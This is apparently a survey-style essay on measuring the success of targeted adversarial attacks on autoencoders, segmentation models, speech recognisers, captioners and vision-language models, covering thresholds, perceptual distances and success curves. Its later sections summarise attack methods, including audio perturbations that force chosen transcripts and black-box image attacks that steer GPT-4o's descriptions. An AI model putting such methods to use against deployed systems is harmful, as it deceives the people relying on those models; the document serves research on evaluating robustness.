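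Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) had this trouble in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent codes, and the decoder works from a random draw from that distribution. When they minimised the distance between the output and the target directly, they only blurred the output. They don't say why, but the smeared line is a plausible explanation.

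Models trained on squared error tend to blur even without an attack. For a random picture X with average m, and any single output c,

E‖X − c‖² = E‖X − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²

Only the second term depends on c, so the best output is the average m. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) applies this to variational autoencoders and shows that the ideal decoder returns the average of all the pictures that could have led to a given latent code. Those pictures may have little in common. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) demonstrates the effect on black-and-white digits with added noise. The denoiser with the smallest expected squared error produced blurry pictures, unlike any of the originals.

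Natural pictures make this worse because most of their power is in the low frequencies, meaning broad areas of light and dark. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) explains that these areas dominate the squared error and fine detail counts for little. An attack can therefore achieve a small ℓ2 distance to the payment request when the light and dark areas match but the text is unreadable.

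### Distances that follow perception

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two pictures in small windows. From each pair of windows a and b it takes the average brightnesses μ, the standard deviations σ and the covariance σ_ab. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

SSIM = [2μ_aμ_b / (μ_a² + μ_b²)] × [2σ_ab / (σ_a² + σ_b²)]

SSIM gives identical windows a score of 1. If a window of grey texture has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, either brightening it all by 0.05 or halving its contrast causes a root mean square error of 0.05. But the brighter window scores 0.995 and the faded one 0.8. Blur fades fine texture in much the same way, so SSIM penalises it more heavily than ℓ2 does. SSIM still compares pixels at matching positions, and Zhang, Isola and colleagues note that it wasn't designed to handle spatial ambiguity.

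Their own measure is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a method for detecting generated pictures, describes the computation:

1. Feed both pictures to an image classifier and record the activations at several layers (five for the network VGG16).
2. Multiply each channel of the activations by a learned weight.
3. Measure the difference between the two pictures' activations at every position.
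4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

*Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022), a survey, writes this as

d(a, b) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (F_l,hw(a) − F_l,hw(b))‖²

where F_l,hw is the list of activations at one position of layer l, H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. Because of the square, LPIPS doesn't obey the triangle inequality. If f(x + δ) is 0.1 from f(t) and f(t) is 0.1 from t, the total may be as much as 0.4. The square root of LPIPS is an ordinary straight-line distance between lists of activations, so it does obey the inequality.

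To test such measures, Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements of small picture patches. Each person saw a patch and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. Activations from trained classifiers and from networks trained without human labels matched people's choices far better than SSIM did, while those from networks with random weights did much worse. In a second test, people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. The second test is more useful for setting a tolerance, because it can show at what distance people stop confusing an output with the target.

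*Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) finds that LPIPS is very good at comparing patches but weaker at predicting overall quality ratings, especially for distortions it wasn't trained on. The half-formed pictures that attacks produce may well be distortions of that sort. LPIPS also uses features from a classifier of photographs, and there is no obvious reason to trust those on a depth map or a forecast. Transcripts need a measure such as word error rate, label maps need one such as overlap, and partial targets need separate errors inside and outside the target area.

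### The attack loss need not be the judge

The attack loss must supply a useful gradient even when the output is far from the target. The distance used to judge the result needs no gradient, but it must measure something that matters to a victim or an attacker. Using different functions for the two is normal. After their direct attack failed, Tabacof and colleagues minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent codes of the altered picture and the target, but judged the results by the ℓ2 distance between the output picture and the target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions, and its value can change when they are swapped, so it isn't a true distance, but this does no harm in a loss.

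A loss can penalise an output that the success test accepts. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, attacked models that predict a steering angle. In some attacks, they minimised the distance to f(x) + Δ, the original prediction shifted by a fixed amount, but they counted an attack as successful whenever the prediction moved by more than Δ. A prediction that overshot the target therefore increased the loss but still passed the test.

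Judging an attack by its own loss is risky when the loss comes from a neural network. An attacker who minimises LPIPS searches for pictures that its network scores as close to the target, and that network may have adversarial examples of its own. A second measure or a few human viewers would catch such cases. Comparisons between attacks need the same care, because judging by ℓ2 favours a method that minimises ℓ2 over one that minimises something else.

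### Anchoring the scale

An output distance of 4 means little by itself. Two other distances, both easy to measure, show whether it is small:

- the distance before the attack, d(f(x), t), from the untouched output to the target
- the reconstruction error, d(f(t), t), for models that copy their input

A sensible tolerance lies below the distance before the attack, because otherwise doing nothing would count as a success. If it also lies above the reconstruction error, at least one input (the target itself) meets it. The two anchors also give a normalised distance:

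(d(f(x + δ), t) − d(f(t), t)) / (d(f(x), t) − d(f(t), t))

If the untouched output is 10 from the target, the reconstruction error is 2 and the attack leaves a distance of 4, the normalised distance is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. The attack has removed three quarters of the distance above the reconstruction error. The value can fall below 0 because the error floor may be lower than the reconstruction error.

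Normalising the distance helps in comparing models, but it can mislead about whether an attack would fool a victim. A normalised distance of 0 means that the output is as close to the target as the model's own copy of the target, so if the model copies badly, the output may still not fool anyone.

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, use only the first anchor. Their Deformation Robustness Score for a targeted attack is

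DRS = min(exp(1 − d(f(x), t) / d(f(x + δ), t)), 1)

with root mean square error as d and a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. A score of 1 means that the forecast came no closer to the target. Halving the distance gives e⁻¹ = 0.37, and quartering it gives e⁻³ = 0.05. Since the formula doesn't subtract the error floor, the best possible attack can look weak. If the untouched output is 10 from the target and the floor is 5, no attack can push the score below 0.37.

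The same researchers also consider attackers who want to keep the forecast between a lower and an upper bound at every hour. The bounded error for this goal is zero inside the band and counts only the excess outside it. If the band runs from τ below the target to τ above it, the bounded error is zero exactly when the forecast meets the tolerance τ under L∞.

### Where a tolerance can come from

Human judgement is the natural source for the tolerance when the attacker wants to affect what people see. In *Disrupting Deepfakes*, Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) perturbed photographs of faces to protect them, so that face-editing models would produce damaged output. They ordered damaged outputs by distance from the undamaged ones and saw very noticeable distortions from 0.05 upwards, so they made 0.05 their threshold, a minimum distance from the undamaged output. For a target output, the experimenter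 would instead order pictures by their distance from the target and look for the point where viewers stop accepting them.

Reusing a threshold like this in another experiment requires knowing how the distance was calculated. For one model, Ruiz and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 0.017 and an average absolute error of 0.090. A root mean square error can't be smaller than the average absolute error, so their L2 figures are probably mean squared errors. In that case, a threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 per value.

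*LEAT* (2023), a later method for the same task, reports that a large pixel distance doesn't always mean a successful disruption. It counts a disruption as successful if the pixel distance exceeds 0.05, a measure of lost identity exceeds 0.6, or LPIPS exceeds 0.4. Meeting any one condition is enough for a defender who only needs to spoil the picture somehow. An attack aimed at a target output should normally have to meet all its conditions, because a forged portrait can have the right colours and still show the wrong face.

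The tolerance can also be based on the model's ordinary error. If a model's forecasts are usually off by 5 units, a manipulated forecast within 5 units of the target is about as close to the target as an unmanipulated forecast usually is to the true value. The two wind power models that Heinrich and colleagues attacked had ordinary errors of 5.24 and 12.90 per cent of installed capacity. This rule would give the less accurate model a looser tolerance, so attacks on it would succeed more easily partly because its forecasts are worse.

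Heinrich and colleagues compare the error under attack with the ordinary error and set no threshold. Their Performance Robustness Score is exp(1 − attacked error / ordinary error), capped at 1, where both errors are distances from the true value. They combine it with the DRS in a weighted harmonic mean, the Total Adversarial Robustness Score. The total is useful to a victim, who is harmed by a bad forecast whether or not it is the one the attacker wanted. But a low total doesn't show that the attacker reached the target. With equal weights, an attack that ruins the forecast (a Performance Robustness Score of 0.05) without bringing it any closer to the target (a DRS of 1) gets a total of about 0.1.

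The third source is the consequence of acting on the output. Deng and colleagues set their steering threshold at 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1, partly because an error that large would add up to a significant displacement of the car. The threshold was about three times the ordinary error of their three driving models, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. Their other reason was that the success rates of all five attacks began to fall at 0.3. This reason is weaker because it bases the threshold on the attacks' results, whereas the displacement caused by a given error doesn't depend on how well the attacks perform.

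Whatever its source, a threshold should be too strict to meet by accident. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) checks this with random noise. Its attacks on models that predict a number from recordings of brain activity succeeded if they raised that number by at least 0.2. Random noise never did so, even when its distortion was large. By the same check, τ is too loose for a target output if random perturbations of size ε often bring the model's output within τ of the target.

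### The distortion–distortion curve

Tabacof and colleagues avoided choosing a tolerance. They found that keeping the perturbation imperceptible left the outputs too different from the targets. So for each of 25 pairs of original and target pictures, they minimised a weighted sum using 100 different weighting constants and plotted all the results.

The horizontal axis is the ℓ2 distance between the altered input and the original, divided by the distance between the original and the target. At 1, the change is as large as replacing the original with the target. The vertical axis is the normalised distance from the output to the target. Because the autoencoders were random, each point is an average over 100 draws. The curves fell in a nearly straight line and then levelled off at a "hinge", where the output was essentially the model's reconstruction of the target. A hinge further to the right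 meant that the attack needed more distortion.

Two years later, in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) named the plot the distortion–distortion curve and summarized it by the area under it (AUDDC). For each pair of images, they ran the attack with 51 constants, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area below. An area near 1 means that even large distortions achieve little. Their averages for different models and datasets ranged from 0.09 to 0.97. They also tried the slope of a fitted line as a measure, but the area agreed better with their own impression of the images.

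The points come from a weighted sum of perturbation size and distance to the target output, which can miss some of the best attacks. In the earlier example with three perturbations, it misses the one with size 6 and distance 6. A straight line between the other two points gives a distance of 4 at size 6, so connecting points this way can make a model look easier to attack than it is. A search that gets stuck makes the model look harder to attack.

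### Two curves with nearly the same area

Suppose the same attack on models A and B leaves these output distances, on a scale where 1 is the distance before the attack and 0 is an exact match:

| Input distortion | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance left, model A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Distance left, model B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The area under each stretch is its width times the average of its two ends. For A this gives 0.17 + 0.11 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.37, and for B 0.14 + 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.39. By area, the models are about equally resistant, with B slightly ahead. The distortion that an attacker needs for a given tolerance gives a different picture:

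| Tolerance | Distortion needed, A | Distortion needed, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | never reached |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | never reached |

An attacker who accepts a rough likeness (τ = 0.4) needs half as much distortion for B as for A. One who needs a good likeness (τ = 0.2) can succeed against A but not against B. An area computed without a tolerance can't show which model is safer, because the answer depends on the tolerance.

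The AUDDC doesn't quite avoid the choice of a tolerance, because it equals the average distortion needed over all tolerances from 0 to 1, with a distortion of 1 wherever the attack never succeeds. It therefore gives a tolerance of 0.9, which hardly anyone would accept, the same weight as a tolerance of 0.2. It also gives large distortions the same weight as small ones. Almost a third of B's area lies beyond a distortion of 0.6, where the altered input probably no longer passes for the original. If we count only distortions up to 0.4, the areas are 0.28 for A and 0.21 for B, and A comes out ahead.

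The scale matters just as much. Suppose the reconstruction errors are 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues would subtract each model's error from its curve and stretch the result to run from 1 to 0, which changes the areas to 0.30 for A and 0.13 for B. B now looks far easier to attack, because its poor copy of the target counts as a perfect result. Squaring the distances on the original scale also reverses the order, with areas of 0.235 for A and 0.195 for B.

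Tabacof and colleagues saw a related effect when they attacked classifiers. The probability of the target class jumped suddenly as the distortion grew. When they instead plotted the logit, the score from which the classifier computes that probability, it rose almost linearly with the distortion. Some of the apparent difference between attacking classifiers and attacking autoencoders therefore came from plotting probabilities rather than logits.

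### Success over a range of tolerances

A more informative report fixes the budget and gives the share of attacks that succeed at each tolerance. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, do this for attacks that make a model describe one picture as if it were another. They score the similarity s between the model's descriptions of the altered picture and of the target, from 0 to 1, and compute

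ASR(τ) = percentage of attacks with s > τ

for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Because s is a similarity, a higher τ is stricter here, the reverse of a tolerance on distance. Their headline results use 0.5. At the strictest thresholds, many of the curves approach zero and the gap between the two methods in the comparison narrows, so the size of an advantage depends on where one measures it.

They also report the average similarity, which doesn't need a threshold. But the average equals the area under the success curve (with success as a fraction), so it loses information in the same way as the AUDDC. Suppose one attack leaves a distance of 0.5 on every picture, while another matches half the targets exactly and leaves a distance of 1 on the rest. Both average 0.5, but the first never succeeds at a tolerance of 0.3 and always succeeds at 0.6, while the second succeeds half the time at either tolerance.

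Averages from real experiments also obscure such differences. In one experiment by Ruiz and colleagues, the average distance was 0.046, just below their threshold of 0.05, yet 34.9 per cent of the pictures exceeded it. Doubling the budget raised the average to 0.098 and the success rate to 93.9 per cent.

Sometimes the choice of threshold makes little difference to a comparison. *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations* (2020) repeats its main experiments at thresholds between 0.005 and 0.025, and the same method performs best each time. Ruiz and colleagues also use two of the models in these experiments, StarGAN and GANimation, but with a threshold of 0.05, so the success rates in the two papers aren't comparable.

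In other cases, a stricter test changes the conclusion. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) attacked image classifiers and counted a success at level K only if the original label dropped out of the top K. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, nearly always just swapped the top two labels, so it passed at K = 1 but almost never at K = 2. The area under its success curve was 0.02 on all four classifiers, compared with 0.68 to 0.83 for projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps to raise the model's error.

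Mopuri and colleagues also propose counting a changed label only if its meaning is far enough from the original label's, with a threshold that depends on where the classifier will be used. In a household, for example, confusing two breeds of dog may be harmless, but confusing a dog with a vehicle may not be. The tolerance for a target output also depends on its use, since a tolerance that suits a prank picture would be far too loose for a forged contract.

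Experimenters can allow all these comparisons by publishing the final distance for every pair of input and target, at several budgets, along with the two anchors. If they want a single success rate as a headline figure, they should base its tolerance on human judgments or on the consequences of the output, and fix it before running the attacks.

### Adversarial gain

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, take a different approach, borrowed from control theory. Instead of limiting the input change and testing the output against a threshold, they divide one by the other:

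gain = distance between f(x) and f(x + δ) / distance between x and x + δ

The measure was developed for language models, where even a small edit can change what a sentence means, so a different output may be correct. It allows large edits but requires the output to change in proportion. The gain is the ratio of the change in output to the change in input, and computing it for random pairs of ordinary inputs shows what gain is normal. In an experiment on summarising news, the average gain was 2.17 for ordinary pairs and 134.62 for attacks.

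The second figure depends heavily on very small denominators. In one example, the attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" in a sentence about a Palestinian prime minister, and the subject of the summary changed from a soldier's release to truce efforts. The measured input distance was 0.00 and the output distance 0.46, for a gain of 4,693.82. This gain is roughly 0.46 divided by 0.0001, the constant that Henderson and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.001, the gain would have been about 460.

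In a second experiment, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the confidence interval for the average gain ran from −1.93 to 25.32, although a ratio of two distances can't be negative. A few huge values probably dominate the average. When Henderson and colleagues counted changed words instead of comparing meanings, the denominator was never close to zero, and the interval ran only from 0.115 to 0.127.

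Gain as defined above rewards any change in the output, in whatever direction. For targeted attacks, Henderson and colleagues suggest using the difference between two distances, from the original to the target and from the adversarial example to the target. They don't test this or give a full formula, but a natural version is

targeted gain = (d(f(x), t) − d(f(x + δ), t)) / ‖δ‖

which is the progress towards the target per unit of input change. On the two curves above, the gain against A is 1.5 up to a distortion of 0.6 and then falls. The gain against B is 3 at a distortion of 0.2 and only 0.7 at a distortion of 1. The highest gain is thus twice as large for B, even though the attack never gets within 0.2 of the target there. Gain measures how efficiently an attack starts, and a tolerance is still necessary to tell whether it arrives.

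Henderson and colleagues also warn that reaching the target doesn't always mean the model made a mistake. An earlier attack on a translation system aimed to make the German output contain "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"). It succeeded by putting the words "dog" and "sit" into the English sentence, and the system translated them correctly. The output met the target only because the attack had changed the input's meaning, which no output distance can detect.

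## Label maps, transcripts and captions: outputs made of discrete parts

Some models build their output from discrete parts and choose each one from a fixed list. A segmentation model gives every pixel of a street scene one of, say, 19 labels, a speech recogniser picks letters, and a captioning model picks words. An attacker can sometimes make such a model produce the target output exactly, with a tolerance of zero. Each position works like a classifier, so the target option only needs the highest score there. If it scores clearly higher than the others at every position, a slightly different input gives the same output. The inputs that produce the target therefore fill a region with nonzero volume, as they do for a target class.

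Each extra part adds conditions that the input has to meet. With 19 labels, a pixel gets the right one only if that label's score beats 18 others, so a map of 1024 by 512 pixels sets about 9.4 million conditions. If an attack got each part right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, it would get a ten-word caption entirely right about 90 per cent of the time, but its chance of a perfect map would be about 1 in 10^2,288. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so the real odds are better. Even so, the experiments on label maps below accept partial agreement, while those on transcripts and short captions often demand a perfect match.

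### Pixel agreement and overlap

The simplest way to compare two label maps is pixel agreement, the share of pixels that have the same label in both. In a map of 1024 by 2048 pixels, 99 per cent agreement allows about 21,000 wrong pixels. A pedestrian 300 pixels tall and 65 wide on average covers 19,500. If the target is an empty street, an attack can therefore reach 99 per cent agreement while the output map still labels the whole pedestrian.

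Intersection over union (IoU) compares the maps one class at a time:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For a given class, TP is the number of pixels that have the label in both maps, FP the number that have it only in the output, and FN the number that have it only in the target. In the example, the output has 19,500 pedestrian pixels and the target has none, so the IoU for pedestrians is 0.

Averaging over classes can again hide this failure. Suppose the target labels the pedestrian's pixels as road, giving 800,000 road pixels in all, and every class except road and pedestrian matches perfectly. The IoU for road is 780,500/800,000 = 0.976. The mean over all 19 classes is 0.946, which might look like a success. If the experimenter averages only over the 18 classes that appear in the target, the mean rises to 0.999.

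IoU is also a poor measure of how well an attack has removed an object from the output. If the target contains no pedestrians, the IoU for that class is 0 whether the output has one pedestrian pixel or a crowd, and undefined if the output has none. IoU works better when the target has an object in a particular place. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it for attacks on models that draw a box around whatever a phrase describes. An attack succeeds if the IoU between the model's box and the attacker's target box exceeds 0.5. For two boxes of the same size, this allows a sideways shift of almost a third of their width.

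### Hiding pedestrians

The first attacks on label maps avoided these problems by counting the removed object and the background separately. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, tried to hide every pedestrian in photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They used a dynamic target, which gave the pedestrian pixels the labels of their surroundings. With a budget of about 10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, they changed the label of over 85 per cent of pedestrian pixels and preserved over 97 per cent of the background. The first figure counts any new label, so a pedestrian pixel relabelled as car counts as hidden even where the target label is road. When they kept only the noise on the pedestrians, they still hid most of the pedestrian pixels, though fewer with small budgets.

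Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, looked for a single noise pattern that would produce the target output on any photograph. They computed it from up to 2,975 training images and tested it on 500 others. They tried a static target, the same street-scene label map for every image, and measured success by how many pixels matched it. They also tried a dynamic target, each image's own label map with the pedestrians removed.

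| Budget | Static target: pixels matching | Dynamic target: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic target: background preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

Most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so two unrelated maps agree on many pixels. This overlap probably accounts for part of the 60.9 per cent at the smallest budget. But at a budget of 10, the model output nearly the same map for scenes that looked nothing like it.

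The dynamic results depend on how the attack loss weighs hiding pedestrians against preserving the background. With equal weight on every pixel, the attack hid 41 per cent of pedestrian pixels and preserved 96 per cent of the background. Metzen and colleagues produced the 92 and 86 per cent in the table by giving pedestrian pixels a weight of 0.9999 and background pixels a weight of 0.0001. If pedestrians covered 1 per cent of a scene, overall pixel agreement with the target would be at most 95 per cent for the first attack and 86 per cent for the second. Leaving the image unchanged would give 99 per cent, so the second attack, though more useful, would rank last by pixel agreement.

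A change to the input that fixes one pixel's label may also spoil another's, because each output pixel depends on a large patch of the input and these patches overlap. The usual loss for segmentation makes this worse because it keeps rewarding higher confidence in labels that already match the target. Metzen and colleagues therefore drop a pixel from the loss while the model gives its target label more than 75 per cent confidence. The remaining errors in the dynamic case came partly from using one perturbation for every scene. Perturbations made for a single image achieved both aims almost perfectly.

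They also added the static noise pattern to inputs for a different network, PSPNet. Its mean IoU with the correct labels fell from 75.8 to 8.8 per cent, but its IoU with the attacker's target was only 9.5 per cent. The noise ruined the output without producing the target, which the drop in accuracy alone would not have shown.

### Houdini and scores without a gradient

Researchers usually judge segmentation by IoU and speech recognition by the word error rate. The word error rate is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the output into the reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference. An attacker can't use gradient descent to minimise the word error rate between the output and the target directly, because a tiny change to a recording usually leaves the transcript unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Where the transcript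 does change, the rate jumps and has no gradient. The same is true of IoU.

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, built a substitute loss that does have a useful gradient. For a targeted attack it works like this:

1. The model gives every possible complete output a score g, and it outputs ŷ, the one with the highest score.
2. The attacker computes the task's own error ℓ(ŷ, t), such as the word error rate between the output and the target.
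3. The attacker multiplies this error by a probability that depends on the scores:

 H = P[γ > g(x, t) − g(x, ŷ)] · ℓ(ŷ, t)

 where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution.
4. The scores change smoothly with the input, so H has a gradient. Following it downhill raises the target's score and lowers the score of the current output.

Since ŷ has the highest score, the difference in the brackets is never positive, and the probability lies between a half and 1. H is therefore between half the task error and all of it. Suppose the target has four words, the output gets two of them wrong, and the target's score is 1 below the output's. The task error is 0.5, the probability is 0.84, and H is 0.42. When the model outputs the target, the task error and H are both zero.

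If s is the difference between the two scores, the slope of H with respect to each score has size

e^(−s²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, t) / √(2π)

With a single transcript, the task error (here, the word error rate) changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. An attack with a fixed step length, such as the fast gradient sign method, would therefore take the same step whatever the word error rate was. The task error has more influence when the gradient sums terms from many pixels or body joints, because it can then weight some terms more than others.

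Cisse and colleagues tested Houdini on a model that locates a person's joints. The standard measure for this task has a built-in tolerance, counting a joint as correct if it is within half a head's length of the right position. The targeted attack aimed to make the model place the joints as in another photograph. When half the joints counted as correct, the root mean square perturbation was 0.0049 with Houdini and 0.0050 with the model's ordinary training loss. When the attacks ran to the end, the figures were 0.0079 and 0.0089. Houdini's advantage was much larger in untargeted attacks, where its final perturbation was about half that of the ordinary loss.

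The targeted results on segmentation were also mixed. Houdini needed about 27 per cent less perturbation to get halfway on mean IoU, but slightly more by the end of the run. The example pictures are more striking. In one, the label map for a street scene has the shape of a minion, the cartoon character.

Targeted attacks on speech worked only partly. Cisse and colleagues report that the output moved towards the target if the target sounded similar to the original words, but not reliably otherwise. In one example, the speaker says "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target is "a green thank saint frenzier". The attacked model returned "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Turning that into the five-word target takes three word edits, a word error rate of 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the spoken words. In their other example, the attack raised the word error rate against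 the target from 87.5 to 125 per cent, although the output may sound a bit more like the target.

### Every character of a transcript

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, overcame this limit within a year. They attacked Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech and counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target phrase character for character.

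DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, to the space and to a blank symbol. The decoder turns a sequence of symbols into text by merging repeats and then deleting blanks. Many sequences, called alignments, can therefore give the same text. With three frames, the word "hi" has five alignments: hhi, hii, hi_, h_i and _hi, where the underscore is the blank.

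The training loss for such models, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all the alignments that give the desired phrase:

CTC loss = −ln Σ_π Π_i p_i(π_i)

Here π runs over the alignments, and p_i(π_i) is the probability of the alignment's symbol at frame i. If the five alignments for "hi" have a total probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The attack can succeed before the loss reaches zero, because the target phrase only has to be more probable than the alternatives. In one example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript matched the target phrase once the loss fell below 10.

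Their attack minimises a weighted sum of the squared perturbation and the CTC loss, with a cap on how loud the perturbation may be. Each time it finds a solution, it lowers the cap and continues, until it can't find another. They tested it on 100 recordings, with ten wrong transcripts chosen at random for each, and it succeeded on every pair. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels quieter than the recording's, or about 3 per cent of its amplitude. In 95 per cent of cases, it was between 15 and 45 decibels quieter, or between about 18 and 0.6 per cent of the amplitude.

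Every attack succeeded, so the difficulty of longer targets has to be measured by distortion rather than success rate. Each extra character added roughly 0.1 decibels of distortion, so 50 more characters would make the perturbation about 1.8 times as large. Longer recordings were easier to attack, perhaps because they contain more sounds that the attacker can use or silence. The easiest target was an empty transcript, with perturbations more than 45 decibels quieter than the recording.

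Carlini and Wagner then improved the loss in a way similar to what Metzen and colleagues had done for pixels. If the target is ABCD and the model already outputs ABCX, minimizing the CTC loss keeps making the A more like an A, although only the X needs to change. The new loss fixes one alignment and ignores every frame where the target symbol already scores highest. It also gives each frame its own weight, so a difficult character doesn't require a higher weight on every frame. These changes reduced the average perturbation to 38 decibels below the recording, less than half the earlier amplitude.

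The improved attack guarantees the exact target phrase only with a greedy decoder, which picks the most likely symbol in each frame. With a beam-search decoder, which compares several candidate alignments, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original words but not identical to it. Those attempts fail under the exact criterion but would receive partial credit under a graded measure.

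The number of frames also limits how long a target can be. Each frame holds at most one character, which allows 50 characters per second, so no perturbation can make a one-second clip transcribe as 60 characters. At the maximum, only one alignment of characters to frames is possible. The average perturbation for these targets was only 18 decibels quieter than the recording, ten times the amplitude the improved attack used for ordinary phrases.

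The region of inputs that produce the target output can also be thin. Random noise too weak to affect the transcripts of ordinary recordings destroyed the target transcript. Making the attack withstand such noise required a perturbation about 10 decibels louder, and withstanding MP3 compression required one about 15 decibels louder. The adversarial recordings also stopped working when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone.

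### Exact match or edit distance

Requiring an exact match avoids having to choose a tolerance, and nobody can dispute the result. It suits short phrases, where a single word may decide what happens. Suppose the target is "open the door". The outputs "open a door" and "shut the door" each have one wrong word out of three, a word error rate of 33 per cent, but only the first would get the attacker in. Counting character edits doesn't help much, because the first output needs three and the second four.

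Edit distance is more useful when attacks fail. It distinguishes a transcript that is one letter short of the target from one that got no closer to it, and it can show whether a larger budget would help. A sensible report would give the exact-match success rate, then the edit distance for the failures, with the distance before the attack as a baseline.

### A sentence or its keywords

Several captions may describe a picture equally well. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked the captioning model Show-and-Tell using both a strict and a looser criterion for success. The strict criterion required the caption to match the target sentence exactly, while the looser one required it to contain one, two or three chosen keywords in any order.

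| Criterion | Success rate | Average L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 95.8% | 2.213 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 |

Surprisingly, two or three keywords took more perturbation than a whole sentence. Chen and colleagues drew the keywords from captions that the model had generated for other pictures, so an attack that produced one of those captions exactly would also pass the keyword test. The smallest perturbation for the keywords therefore can't be larger than the smallest one for the sentence they came from. The search was probably harder. A full sentence specifies the word at each position, but with keywords the attack must also find a position for each one. If "dog" and "cat" are the top two candidates for the second word, only one can appear there. To reduce such collisions, the attack ignores a position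 for one keyword while another is the top candidate there.

The exact-sentence attack, like the improved attack on transcripts, stops raising a word's score once that word leads by a set margin. Its targets were the model's own captions for other pictures, so the model could produce all of them. The 95.8 per cent success rate therefore applies to sentences in the model's style. An attacker who wants an unusual sentence should expect a lower rate, since a model trained without passive sentences, for example, might never write one.

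For the 4.2 per cent of exact attacks that failed, Chen and colleagues measured how close the captions came to the target. They used several scores, including BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two sentences share. The BLEU score for single words rose from 0.57 to 0.73 as the average perturbation grew from 1.7 to 3.4, but was still only 0.72 at a perturbation of 23. When three-keyword attacks failed, the captions contained about 1.5 of the keywords on average at the larger settings.

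An attack that fools the image classifier inside the captioning model often fails to put the target label in the caption. Chen and colleagues made that classifier return a chosen label every time, but at most 34.5 per cent of the resulting captions contained the label or a broader term for it, such as "food" for "broccoli". The perturbations were also larger than those that made the captioning model produce exact sentences.

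A target caption can also fall between an exact sentence and a list of keywords. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a later attack that requires particular words at particular positions and leaves the rest of the sentence open. This is stricter than a keyword list, under which "a dog chasing a man" would count as a success even if the attacker wanted "a man chasing a dog".

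When Chen and colleagues tested their altered pictures on a second captioning model, they no longer required the exact target sentence, because two models often describe the same picture differently. As a baseline, they used the similarity between the two models' captions for unaltered pictures, a BLEU score of 0.352 for sequences of up to four words. With the strongest attack, the second model's captions scored 0.245 against the target sentences, about 70 per cent of the baseline, and only 0.066 against its own original captions.

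### How similar a description has to be

Current vision-language models answer questions about pictures in free text, and the same model may word its answer differently on two runs. Even the model's description of the target picture could therefore fail a test that requires an exact sentence. Researchers instead judge recent attacks by whether the model's description of the altered picture means the same as its description of the target picture. Most of these are black-box attacks. The attackers alter the picture until freely available image encoders represent it much like the target picture, and hope the commercial model will respond in the same way.

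Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, report success in two ways. They labelled each target picture by hand with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many appeared in the model's description. They also had a language model score the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.3 as a success. Their method, M-Attack, compares a random crop of the altered picture with the target at every step, so that details of the target build up across the picture. On 100 pictures, GPT-4o gave these results:

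| Criterion | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one keyword | 30% | 74% | 82% |
| More than half the keywords | 16% | 50% | 54% |
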